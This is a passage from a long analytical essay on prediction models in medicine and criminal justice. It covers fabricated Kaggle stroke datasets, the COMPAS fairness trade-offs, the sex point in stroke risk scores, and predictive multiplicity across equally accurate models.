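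If someone did invent the stroke data, a model trained on them has learned that person's assumptions about stroke. Testing the model on a fifth of the file set aside for that purpose would not reveal this, because the same person invented that fifth. The model could have an excellent AUC on that fifth and still be useless for real patients.

### From a download to a clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models from either dataset. One of the stroke studies, *Explainable and Interpretable Model for the Early Detection of Brain Stroke*, reports an accuracy of 96.97%. In the original file, predicting that nobody had a stroke would be right 95.1% of the time. The study also uses two post-hoc explanation methods to show which features led to a prediction. If the patients never existed, such an explanation can be correct about the model and still give a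 doctor no information about stroke.

Some developers defend their use of the data. The computer engineer M. Karpagam told Nature that researchers often use public datasets to test algorithms and that her team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions. Invented data can be useful for checking whether a program runs or how fast. But 67% of the stroke studies and 80% of the diabetes studies made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*.

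Other authors supplied the stroke file's missing source themselves. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists some of the sources they gave: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization, and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. At most one of these accounts can be completely true. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, said that most of these authors were "clearly lying".

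There is evidence that three of the models were used clinically, and a medical device patent belonging to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California cited another. Retraction Watch describes one article whose authors said a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another that reported a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were introducing their model in a local heart clinic. These are the developers' own statements, and there is no good information on how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. Developers also turned 11 models into apps or web tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when The Medical Republic reported on the study.

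Eighty-six review articles also cite the models. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect", because readers of a review seldom check the data behind each study. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a review that compares methods, includes ten studies that used data from Kaggle, though not necessarily this dataset, and only three that used electronic health records. A ranking of algorithms based on such studies may be a poor guide to which one works best in a hospital.

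### Retractions and removals

Journals began to retract the studies in spring 2026. By 10 July they had retracted seven, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson and Barnett work. That is about one in 18. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together published 31 of the articles, have said they are investigating or will investigate. Barnett and Gibson want journals to attach a warning to every article that relied on the data.

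In April, the journal Scientific Reports retracted a study because its authors could not show where the data came from or whether the data were accurate. One author had defended the study by listing 25 other articles that used the same dataset.

Kaggle declined to remove the two datasets. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the company relies on users to describe where their data come from and that the datasets did not break its terms. The spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" for developing and comparing models, but said that nobody should use the datasets as primary evidence for medical decisions. This policy is reasonable for data labeled as synthetic, but the stroke data came with a claim that they were from a confidential source, which suggests real patients.

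Kaggle did remove a separate collection of 1,024 photographs that supposedly showed the faces of people who had had a stroke. Its creator said he had gathered them from Google Images for an experiment in generating pictures, according to the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026) in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*. Many of the people had Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. Others were celebrities, including Sylvester Stallone dressed as Rambo. A team had used the photographs to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. Scientific Reports published their paper in December 2025 and retracted it on 29 June 2026.

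Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then matched four of the photographs, several apparently of a child, to an article in the Journal of the Canadian Dental Association. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that the journal complained about copyright and that Kaggle had removed the collection by July. The page now shows only an error message, so a researcher who follows a link to it cannot learn what was wrong with the collection.

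Removing such data may not end their use. Kaggle had earlier taken down 2,940 photographs of children, half of them labelled autistic, which a retired engineer had collected from the internet. Smut Clyde describes how other users then uploaded copies, some with extra photographs.

Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more Kaggle datasets to find out how common the problem is. At the end of July 2026, the stroke dataset was still online and researchers were still using it. Earlier that month, one team had justified using it by noting that more than 100 research articles had used the same data. Retraction Watch found that the team had taken this figure from work by Barnett, who had counted those articles to warn people about them.

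## Can a score be fair to groups whose rates differ?

Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS relied on the Broward County records, which, unlike the Kaggle files, describe real people. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* concluded from these records that the score treated Black defendants unfairly. Northpointe, the developer, concluded from the same records that it didn't. Researchers soon proved that any imperfect score can be disputed in this way when groups have different rearrest rates.

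### Two readings of one table

The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. For their main comparison, they used 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of later records. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
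|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with medium or high scores who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the two error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending raises the ratio to about three to one. The cutoff error that Barenstein later found in the data hardly affects these rates.

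Northpointe based its reply on the last row. A judge can expect about six in ten defendants with a medium or high score to reoffend, whatever their race. Other critics of the investigation checked each score separately and found the scores well calibrated for both groups. The small remaining difference favours Black defendants, who reoffended slightly more often than white defendants in the same risk class.

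### Why both sides could be right

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two sets of figures are connected. The paper starts from the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the model classes *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them as high risk. For each of these people, the high-risk class also contains (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

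FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 36% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 360 |
| Reoffend and classed as high risk | 300 | 216 |
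| Do not reoffend but classed as high risk | 200 | 144 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 22.5% |

Group A has more reoffenders for the model to identify, which brings more false alarms, and those false alarms fall on fewer non-reoffenders. The county could lower group A's false positive rate to 22.5% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the model would then miss 66% of the group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If the county instead applied group B's false positive and false negative rates to both groups, a high-risk label would mean a 73% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B.

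A different threshold doesn't solve this, because the formula holds at every threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

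A short calculation shows why these demands conflict. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, since ten people with a score of 30% will include three reoffenders. If reoffenders have an average score of *y* and non-reoffenders an average of *x*, then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or equivalently p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

In the group of 100 people in the first section, *x* is 0.27 and *y* is 0.37, so *x*/(1 − *y*) is 0.27/0.63, which equals 30/70. Two groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same base rate. The only exception is a perfect score, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

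Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three demands only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning risks, so a judge who estimates them by intuition faces the same conflict.

### Which measure should a court use?

Calibration is a better minimum requirement than equal error rates. If a score of 7 meant a 40% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. Calibration is also a property of the score itself, while error rates depend on a threshold. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that there may be no formal threshold when a score only informs a person's decision. The paper therefore treats whether a model is fair and whether the decisions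 are just as separate questions.

A calibrated score can still be unfair. Suppose half the people in a neighbourhood have a 20% risk of reoffending and half have a 60% risk, and their criminal records show who is in which half. If a county ignores the records and gives everyone a score of 40%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but overstate the risk of the lower-risk half. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) compares this kind of manipulation to redlining, the practice of judging borrowers by where they lived, and warns that nobody can detect it from scores and outcomes alone.

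The false positive rate measures how much harm falls on people who would not have reoffended, which calibration does not measure. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. The gap in average penalties between Black and white non-reoffenders is the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and an extra 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

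The false positive rate is flawed because it can fall without anyone being better off. If police brought in another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, and all of them scored low and never reoffended, the group's false positive rate would drop from 40% to 20%, but the same 200 people would still be wrongly labelled high risk.

A court should therefore insist on calibration, because judges read the scores as risks, and treat a large gap between the groups' false positive rates as a reason to reconsider the consequences of a high score. No calibrated formula can remove that gap while the base rates differ and the predictions remain this poor.

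### Are the base rates themselves fair?

The Broward base rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, are rates of arrest, not of crime. If both groups committed new crimes equally often, police would have to arrest Black offenders only about 1.3 times as often as white offenders to produce these figures. In that case Northpointe's defence would fail, because a score calibrated to arrests would overstate Black defendants' risk of committing a crime relative to white defendants'.

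Arrest data alone cannot show how much of the gap has this cause. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of another instrument, the Level of Service Inventory. Its Canadian authors noticed that racial disparities appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. A 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, also found higher average scores for Black offenders but concluded that bias in the instrument did not explain them. That conclusion leaves open whether police and courts treated people equally before anyone scored them.

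### What would it cost to close the gap?

A county can sometimes close the gap in false positive rates without reducing overall accuracy. Suppose that the 500 high-risk people in group A consist of 250 with a risk of 50% and 250 with a risk of 70%. If the county moves 176 of the first 250 to the low-risk class, it removes 88 false positives and adds 88 false negatives. The total number of mistakes stays the same, but group A's false positive rate falls from 40% to 22.4%, the same as group B's.

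But the model now fails to predict the later arrests of 88 more people, and if the label decides who stays in jail, those arrests may involve victims. The county would also be treating two people with the same 50% risk differently because of their group, which many people would call discrimination. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, examined this trade-off in Broward County. It showed that the safest rule for a given number of detentions uses a single threshold for everyone, while equal error rates generally require a different threshold for each race. It also found that the conflict could be large in practice.

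Better predictions would narrow the gap in false positive rates without separate thresholds. With a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the two groups' rates would be 20% and about 11%, half the original difference. But no instrument in use is nearly that accurate, for the reasons given earlier. An easier option is to look for a fairer model among several that are equally accurate, as researchers have done in Catalonia.

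### Testing whether a gap is real

In a small county, chance alone can produce a difference between two groups' error rates. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to test for this. Joshi trained four kinds of model on data from the US National Institute of Justice and cross-validated them on 250 parts of the records, which gave 250 measurements of every error rate for each race. Joshi then compared the averages using a standard statistical test.

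Which group the models seemed to treat unfairly depended on the measure used. Among people who did not reoffend, all four models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. But among people predicted not to reoffend, the prediction was right more often for white people. Joshi counts this as unfair to white people, because they had to be less likely to reoffend to get the same favourable prediction. Given the impossibility result, we should expect such opposite findings wherever base rates differ.

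A statistically significant gap may also be too small to matter. One that Joshi calls significant was a tenth of a percentage point. The test treats the 250 results as independent, although the models that produced them shared nearly all their training data, so it may overstate how certain the gaps are. A court could use such a test to dismiss a gap that chance might explain, but the court would still have to decide which gaps are unjust.

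### The point for women

The stroke score CHA2DS2-VASc openly counts sex as a risk factor. It gives women a point because older studies found that they had more strokes than men with the same condition. The evidence for this was thin. According to *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, the score's developers used European patients enrolled in 2003 and 2004, and critics thought the sample was too small to prove that the new factors added anything. A Swedish national study then found that women under 65 with no other risk factor were not at higher risk.

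Doctors also gave women anticoagulants less often, and *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* names this undertreatment as another reason for the point. The higher stroke rate may therefore partly reflect worse care. A study summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *Stroke Risk in Women With Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) attributes the difference between the sexes to women's older age and to inequities in cardiovascular care. Arrest rates have a similar problem, but a higher stroke score helps correct the undertreatment by getting women more treatment, whereas a higher recidivism score puts heavily policed men under more supervision.

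European guidelines later offset the extra point for women by setting their treatment threshold one point higher than men's. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline recommended a version without sex, called CHA2DS2-VA, on the grounds that being female changes the risk only at some ages, and that the extra point complicates decisions and leaves out people who are non-binary, transgender or taking sex hormones. Dipak Kotecha, the guideline's senior author, told Medscape Medical News that this was "not really a substantial change", because the earlier thresholds had already differed by sex.

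The recommendation rests on expert consensus, the guideline's lowest grade of evidence. Dan (2025), in *2024 ESC Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines*, objects that it reflects the guideline writers' belief that including sex complicates practice. The data are mixed. *Gender Differences in Atrial Fibrillation* reports that among Danish patients with the same CHA2DS2-VA score, women had a 23% higher stroke risk over five years than men, and it warns that dropping sex could lead doctors to treat fewer women. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men* notes that in Finland, the score with sex predicted better than the score without it in 2007–2008, but that this advantage had shrunk by 2017–2018.

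The version of the score that leaves out sex did better in a British study of nearly 79,000 patients, but the study's main outcome combined strokes and clots with deaths from any cause. Women did better on that outcome because fewer of them died, so the result is weak evidence about stroke.

### What the Tulane study found by age

The largest study of the question, from Tulane University, is *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation* (McGarvey, Lunn and colleagues, 2026). It matched women with men of similar age and health in a database of medical records. Its two main analyses covered about 860,000 patients, and a third covered about 82,000 who were taking anticoagulants. The table shows the one-year stroke rate among women divided by the rate among men, with 95% intervals.

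| Age | No other risk factor | One other risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1.20 (0.91–1.59) | 1.14 (0.92–1.40) |
| 65 to 74 | 0.91 (0.68–1.21) | 1.13 (0.95–1.34) |
| 75 or over | 1.24 (1.09–1.42) | 1.07 (1.01–1.12) |

The oldest group is the only one in which the difference is too large to put down to chance. McGarvey and colleagues conclude that being female raises the risk mainly from the age of 75. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the estimate for healthy women under 65 is almost as high as the one for women over 75. The estimate for the younger women is much less precise because few younger people have strokes.

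A better argument for dropping the point is that it could change the advice only for women under 75, and for them the evidence of extra risk is weak. Everyone aged 75 or over already has 2 points for age, which is enough for treatment to be recommended in Europe. The difference between the sexes is also small where it exists. Among people aged 75 or over with no other risk factor and no anticoagulant, 0.78% of women and 0.62% of men had a stroke within a year, or one extra stroke for every 629 women.

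Both rates are far below the 1.9% a year that Gage and colleagues estimated for the lowest CHADS2 score. The database may have missed some strokes, such as those treated at other hospitals. Even so, assigning the right stroke rate to each score probably matters more than whether women get a point for their sex.

### Three sets of advice for the same two patients

Suppose a man and a woman are both 60 and have atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure. On CHA2DS2-VASc he scores 1 and she scores 2. A doctor following the European guideline ignores her extra point and considers an anticoagulant for both. An American doctor counts it but uses a threshold one point higher for women, so the drug is a reasonable choice for both. In England the extra point still affects treatment, because NICE recommends offering the drug to her and only considering it for him.

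The American thresholds have not changed since the European decision. In August 2026 the country's cardiology societies issued new quality-of-care measures based on the 2023 guideline. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) says that doctors should record a validated stroke score every year. The score no longer has to be CHA2DS2-VASc, according to epocrates' *New AF quality measures elevate prevention, DOAC use, and quality of care* (2026). The federal payment programme still uses different cutoffs for men and women. Its 2026 wording, as reproduced by Healthmonix, leaves out men who score 0 or 1 and women who score 0, 1 or 2.

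### Race in stroke prediction

CHA2DS2-VASc has never included race. *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation* (Gouda et al., 2026) found that race was associated with stroke independently of the score. The European guideline that removed sex from the score also lists Black, Hispanic and Asian ethnicity among the factors a doctor should consider alongside it.

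American doctors long used formulas that included race to estimate risk in the general population. The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013, which estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, have separate versions for Black and white adults. In a 2023 JAMA paper, Chuan Hong and colleagues compared these equations with models designed for stroke and with machine learning, using data on 62,482 American adults. Every model ranked risk less accurately among Black participants than among white participants, and machine learning did not improve on the older equations.

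Unequal base rates do not force a model to rank people less accurately in one group than in another. COMPAS had unequal error rates but ranked Black and white defendants about equally well, with an AUC close to 0.62 for both. A model that ranks people less accurately in one group probably lacks information that matters for that group, and researchers can try to find it.

Later in 2023 the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations as a replacement. They have separate versions for men and women but leave race out. Their developers regard race as a social category, not a biological cause of disease, and worried that including it would make the effects of poverty or poor access to care look like a fixed property of the patient. Doctors can instead add an index of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. The 2025 American blood pressure guideline uses PREVENT to help decide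 who should take medication.

If Black patients have more strokes than white patients with the same blood pressure, age and neighbourhood, equations that leave out race will underestimate Black patients' risk, and some will miss a treatment they need. Researchers can detect this only by checking calibration separately for each race, so hospitals still need to record race even when the equations don't use it. The new American quality measures also encourage health systems to track who receives anticoagulants by sex and race.

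### When does a group trait help the person?

Every person's risk score is based on the average outcome for similar people. A 22-year-old defendant gets 2 points on the Public Safety Assessment because of what other young people did. The objection to using race or sex must therefore rest on more than the use of averages.

Whether it is fair for a score to include sex depends on what the score is used for. In Broward County, 47.5% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. ProPublica notes that Northpointe offers a separate test for women, which the county did not use. A judge there who read the same score the same way for women and men would have overestimated women's risk, a problem that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report from earlier research. Including sex would correct this, but it would also raise men's scores, and a man could then stay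 in jail longer because of what other men had done. A woman's extra point for stroke does no such harm to men, because her prescription does not deprive anyone else of one, and she can refuse it.

Few people would accept the same reasoning applied to race. Among defendants with medium or high scores, Black defendants reoffended slightly more often than white defendants, so adding race to COMPAS could improve its calibration by raising Black defendants' scores. If policing produced part of that difference, Black defendants would then be punished for having been watched more closely. By contrast, a doctor who learns that a group has more strokes because of poor care can give its members better care.

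Some recidivism scores work more like the medical ones. Chouldechova cites the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to direct efforts to reduce reoffending. If a high score leads to a place on a treatment programme, a false positive means that someone gets help he did not need, but if it leads to more frequent checks by an officer, the score again acts as a penalty.

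## Would an equally accurate model have judged the same person differently?

A person can have reason to complain about a score even when it is fair across groups. Researchers who build one model can usually build many others that are about as accurate, and some of those would put the same person in a different risk class.

Suppose 100 people leave prison, and a parole board knows only each person's age and number of earlier arrests. The board considers two rules. The age rule predicts that everyone under 25 will be arrested again, and the record rule predicts the same for everyone with at least five earlier arrests.

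| Group | People | Later arrested | Age rule | Record rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, five or more arrests | 20 | 16 | arrest | arrest |
| Under 25, fewer arrests | 20 | 10 | arrest | no arrest |
| 25 or over, five or more arrests | 20 | 10 | no arrest | arrest |
| 25 or over, fewer arrests | 40 | 8 | no arrest | no arrest |

Each rule makes 32 mistakes, yet the two give opposite predictions for 40 people. A 22-year-old with two arrests is high risk under the age rule and low risk under the record rule. For a 40-year-old with seven arrests, the predictions are reversed. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one rule over the other, because exactly half the people in each disputed group were later arrested.

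If the board adopts the age rule and the 22-year-old asks why he is high risk, the accurate answer is that he is young. But the record rule is equally accurate and would have rated him low risk, so the reason he is given depends on the board's choice of rule as well as on him. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, a 2026 paper on reducing such conflicts, calls the problem a "crisis of justifiability" and notes that it makes decisions harder to contest.

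A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about the same accuracy make different predictions for the same person. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee predictive multiplicity, since two models can use different features and still give everyone the same prediction.

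### How many defendants does the choice affect?

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used ProPublica's COMPAS data to measure how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same defendant. They found the most accurate linear model, then used integer programming to search for models at most 1% less accurate. One of these changed the prediction for over 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, the prediction would depend on which of the models a court chose.

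Two equally accurate models can disagree about more people when their predictions are weak. If two yes-or-no predictions about a person differ, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 5% of people can therefore disagree about at most 10% of them, while two that are each wrong about a third can disagree about up to two thirds.

The choice of model may also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that it affected the predicted rearrest risks of 39% of Black defendants, 49% of white defendants and 98% of Hispanic defendants. One likely reason is that there is less data to learn from when a group is small. The amount of disagreement between models also varied considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models were equally good.

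Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, studied a different source of disagreement, the chance involved in who ends up in the training data. They drew 101 random samples from the same COMPAS training records, trained a random forest on each, and compared the forests' predictions for other defendants. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, give a person the same prediction. If *a* of *B* models predict reoffending and *b* do not, it equals

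1 − 2ab / [B(B − 1)].

When 81 forests predict that a defendant will reoffend and 20 predict the opposite, self-consistency is 1 − 3,240/10,100, or 0.68. An even split gives about 0.5, the lowest possible value. About half the defendants were below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, which means that the choice between the two predictions was little better than a coin toss for them.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that a model should give no prediction when self-consistency is too low. With a minimum of 0.75, the random forests would give no prediction for almost half the defendants. Averaging groups of forests before comparing them reduces that number, but the remaining predictions are then less accurate. A court would have to decide the cases without predictions on its own. Withholding those predictions may be honest, but it makes the model much less useful.

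Cooper and colleagues also found that averaging many models removed most of the differences in error rates between groups. On the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was only 2 or 3 percentage points. They conclude that researchers often mistake the instability of a few models for unfairness. This doesn't show that the COMPAS score is fair. The score is a single fixed formula, and ProPublica directly measured a 22-point gap in its false positive rates.

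### Whole-number scores for Catalan prisoners

Singh and Castillo examined the problem in RisCanvi, the instrument Catalan prisons already use. They used the SLIM method to build new scoring tables from its 43 features.

They coded every feature so that a higher value meant a worse circumstance, and allowed no negative points. Gaining a qualification or overcoming an addiction can therefore never raise a prisoner's score, though it may leave the score unchanged if the table gives that feature no points.

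A second search looked for fairer tables among those with nearly the same accuracy. For each table, the solver calculated the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates across groups based on age, sex and nationality. It did the same for false negative rates, then tried to shrink the larger gap. Using only the highest and lowest rates meant the solver didn't have to compare every pair of groups.

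Singh and Castillo ran the searches from ten random starting points, allowing four hours to find each initial table and two hours for each search for fairer ones. The solver never proved that it had found the best table, but most of the improvement came within the first half hour. They kept the tables whose gaps between groups were close to the smallest they found. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point, this left 78 tables.

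The models were trained on earlier releases and tested on 1,881 releases from 2019. The last row of the results shows a policy that assigns each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 tables gives them.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
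| SLIM | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 tables | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that the model classifies correctly. It is more informative here than plain accuracy, because a model that predicted nobody would reoffend would be right 71% of the time. By this measure, SLIM nearly matched CatBoost, the black-box method that Dribia's audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi.

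The comparison with RisCanvi is harder to interpret. RisCanvi misses most reoffenders partly because its threshold is high, and lowering it would raise RisCanvi's balanced accuracy. Singh and Castillo don't report AUCs, which would show how much better the new tables rank people.

The results for groups are also uncertain. On the 2019 releases, the largest gap in false positive rates between groups was 7.5 points for RisCanvi and 2.5 for SLIM, but SLIM's gap on the training data was 30 points. A department would need to check several years of releases before relying on the 2.5-point figure.

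### How much must the tables agree?

Singh and Castillo adapted self-consistency to a fixed set of models and calculated its lowest possible average. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 30 of every 100 people. If they are all wrong about the same 30, they always agree. They agree least when the mistakes are spread evenly, with exactly three models wrong about each person. Then 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about each person, so the lowest possible average agreement is 24/45, or about 53%.

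For *K* models, let *m* be the average number that are wrong about a person, and let *d* be the part of *m* after the decimal point. The lower bound is

1 − [m(K − m) − d(1 − d)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

If the 78 Catalan tables were each wrong about 35% of people, as SLIM was, the lower bound on agreement would be about 54%. Singh and Castillo found 91% agreement. Nearly 70% of the people released in 2019 got the same prediction from every table, and most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold.

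They conclude that many good models can exist without disagreeing severely about individuals. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) supports part of this conclusion, because the training choices that produced the largest Rashomon sets did not necessarily produce the most conflicting predictions. But in some of its tests, up to about half the predictions depended on the choice of model.

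The Catalan figure of 91% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average over pairs of tables, whereas the 44% that Marx and colleagues found is a share of people. The choice among the 78 tables affects about 30% of prisoners, which is not so far from 44%. The true share could be higher, because Singh and Castillo compared only the tables that their search kept. They acknowledge that some other fair and accurate table might change a particular prisoner's result, and Marx and colleagues searched specifically for models that would change a given person's result.

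The tables also differed widely in the points they gave to each feature. Two tables can both class a prisoner as high risk, one mainly because of his friends and the other because of his record in prison. He would get the same label from either table but a different account of what he should change.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest risk

When a prisoner's result depends on the table, Singh and Castillo propose using the table that gives the lowest risk. A prisoner then counts as high risk only if every table gives that result. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

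In the parole example, this policy would flag only the 20 people under 25 with at least five arrests. The number of people wrongly flagged would fall from 14 to 4, and missed arrests would rise from 18 to 28. There would still be 32 mistakes, but more of them would affect the public and fewer would affect the people leaving prison.

The trade-off was more favourable in the Catalan test. Compared with a typical SLIM table, the policy would have spared about 200 of the 1,881 people a wrong prediction of reoffending and missed about 77 more reoffenders. It also had higher balanced accuracy than a majority vote of the tables or a table picked at random. One reason is that the training data had a surplus of reoffenders, which led a single table to predict reoffending too often. Raising one table's threshold might correct this just as well, but Singh and Castillo did not compare the policy with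 that simpler remedy.

The policy has an advantage over a vote because each result comes from one readable table, which staff can show to the prisoner. Singh and Castillo describe the policy as a built-in appeal, since prisoners rarely have the information or resources to find out that an equally good model would have given them a lower score. Under EU law, a person claiming discrimination must first produce evidence, which is difficult without access to the model.

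Its legal basis is less secure. Before a prisoner is released, Article 67 of Spain's prison law requires a "probability judgment" about their future behaviour. Singh and Castillo argue that the law therefore accepts doubt, and that officials should resolve it in the prisoner's favour. But every forecast involves doubt, including a forecast that someone is safe to release. A prosecutor could reply that a rule for doubts about guilt doesn't determine how much risk the public should bear.

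Two prisoners with similar records could also get their results from different tables, which is awkward to defend as equal treatment. The table could change between one prisoner's assessments. If he completes a treatment programme and the new table gives it little weight, his score may not show the progress. The EU's AI Act requires regular evaluation of high-risk systems, which may lead to retraining and make changes of table more common.

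Someone must also decide which tables to include. Adding a table can lower a prisoner's result but never raise it, so a longer search or a looser standard of accuracy makes the policy more lenient. However, the policy is lenient only compared with the other new models. It would have predicted reoffending for about 750 of the people released in 2019, while RisCanvi predicted it for about 155.

### The same patients under 19 models

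A clinic couldn't copy the lowest-risk policy, because a patient with a low score may go without a useful drug. Singh and Castillo defend the policy only for decisions that burden the person. But patients face the same problem, since an equally accurate model might have scored them differently.

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of this question. It applied 19 prediction methods to the records of 3.66 million patients at English general practices. The models predicted whether a patient would have a stroke, a transient ischaemic attack or coronary heart disease within ten years. All had AUCs of about 0.87.

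Predictions for the same patient nevertheless varied widely between models. Patients with a predicted risk of about 10% on QRISK3, the standard British calculator, had predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2% with one random forest and from 2.4% to 7.2% with one neural network. Of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above a treatment threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

Part of this difference comes from an avoidable error. Many patients move away or die of something else before the ten years are over, and most of the machine learning models counted them as having stayed free of cardiovascular disease, so the risks these models predicted were too low. But when Li and colleagues removed these patients, the predictions still varied as much between models. Even the same type of model gave different risks when they built it with different software.

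Newer work shows that models with the same AUC can still judge the same patient differently. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predicted which of 6,087 patients with leg symptoms had a clot in a deep vein. The models diagnosed an existing condition, so there were no years of follow-up during which patients could drop out. A neural network and a ridge regression (a logistic regression that shrinks its weights) both had an AUC of 0.84. At a risk threshold of 2%, the ridge regression flagged every patient. The neural network correctly cleared 75% of those without a clot but missed 18% of those with one. One patient had a predicted risk of 2.8% with the regression and 1.2% with the network.

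Doctors also choose between published scores, which differ in what they predict. Navickas, Glaveckaitė and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention*, applied nine cardiovascular scores to 11,174 Lithuanians at raised risk. The share who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, ranged from 3% to 67% depending on the score, and only 1.9% qualified under all nine. A patient's prescription can therefore depend on which score the doctor uses, although these scores do not form a Rashomon set, because they cover different outcomes and periods and have different treatment thresholds.

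### Two stroke scores with the same AUC

Researchers have studied this instability less for stroke alone, but the dispute over the point for women is a simple example. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* reports the same AUC, 0.69, for the score with and without the point. If England dropped the point but kept its threshold of 2, the 60-year-old woman in the previous section would lose the firm recommendation of an anticoagulant.

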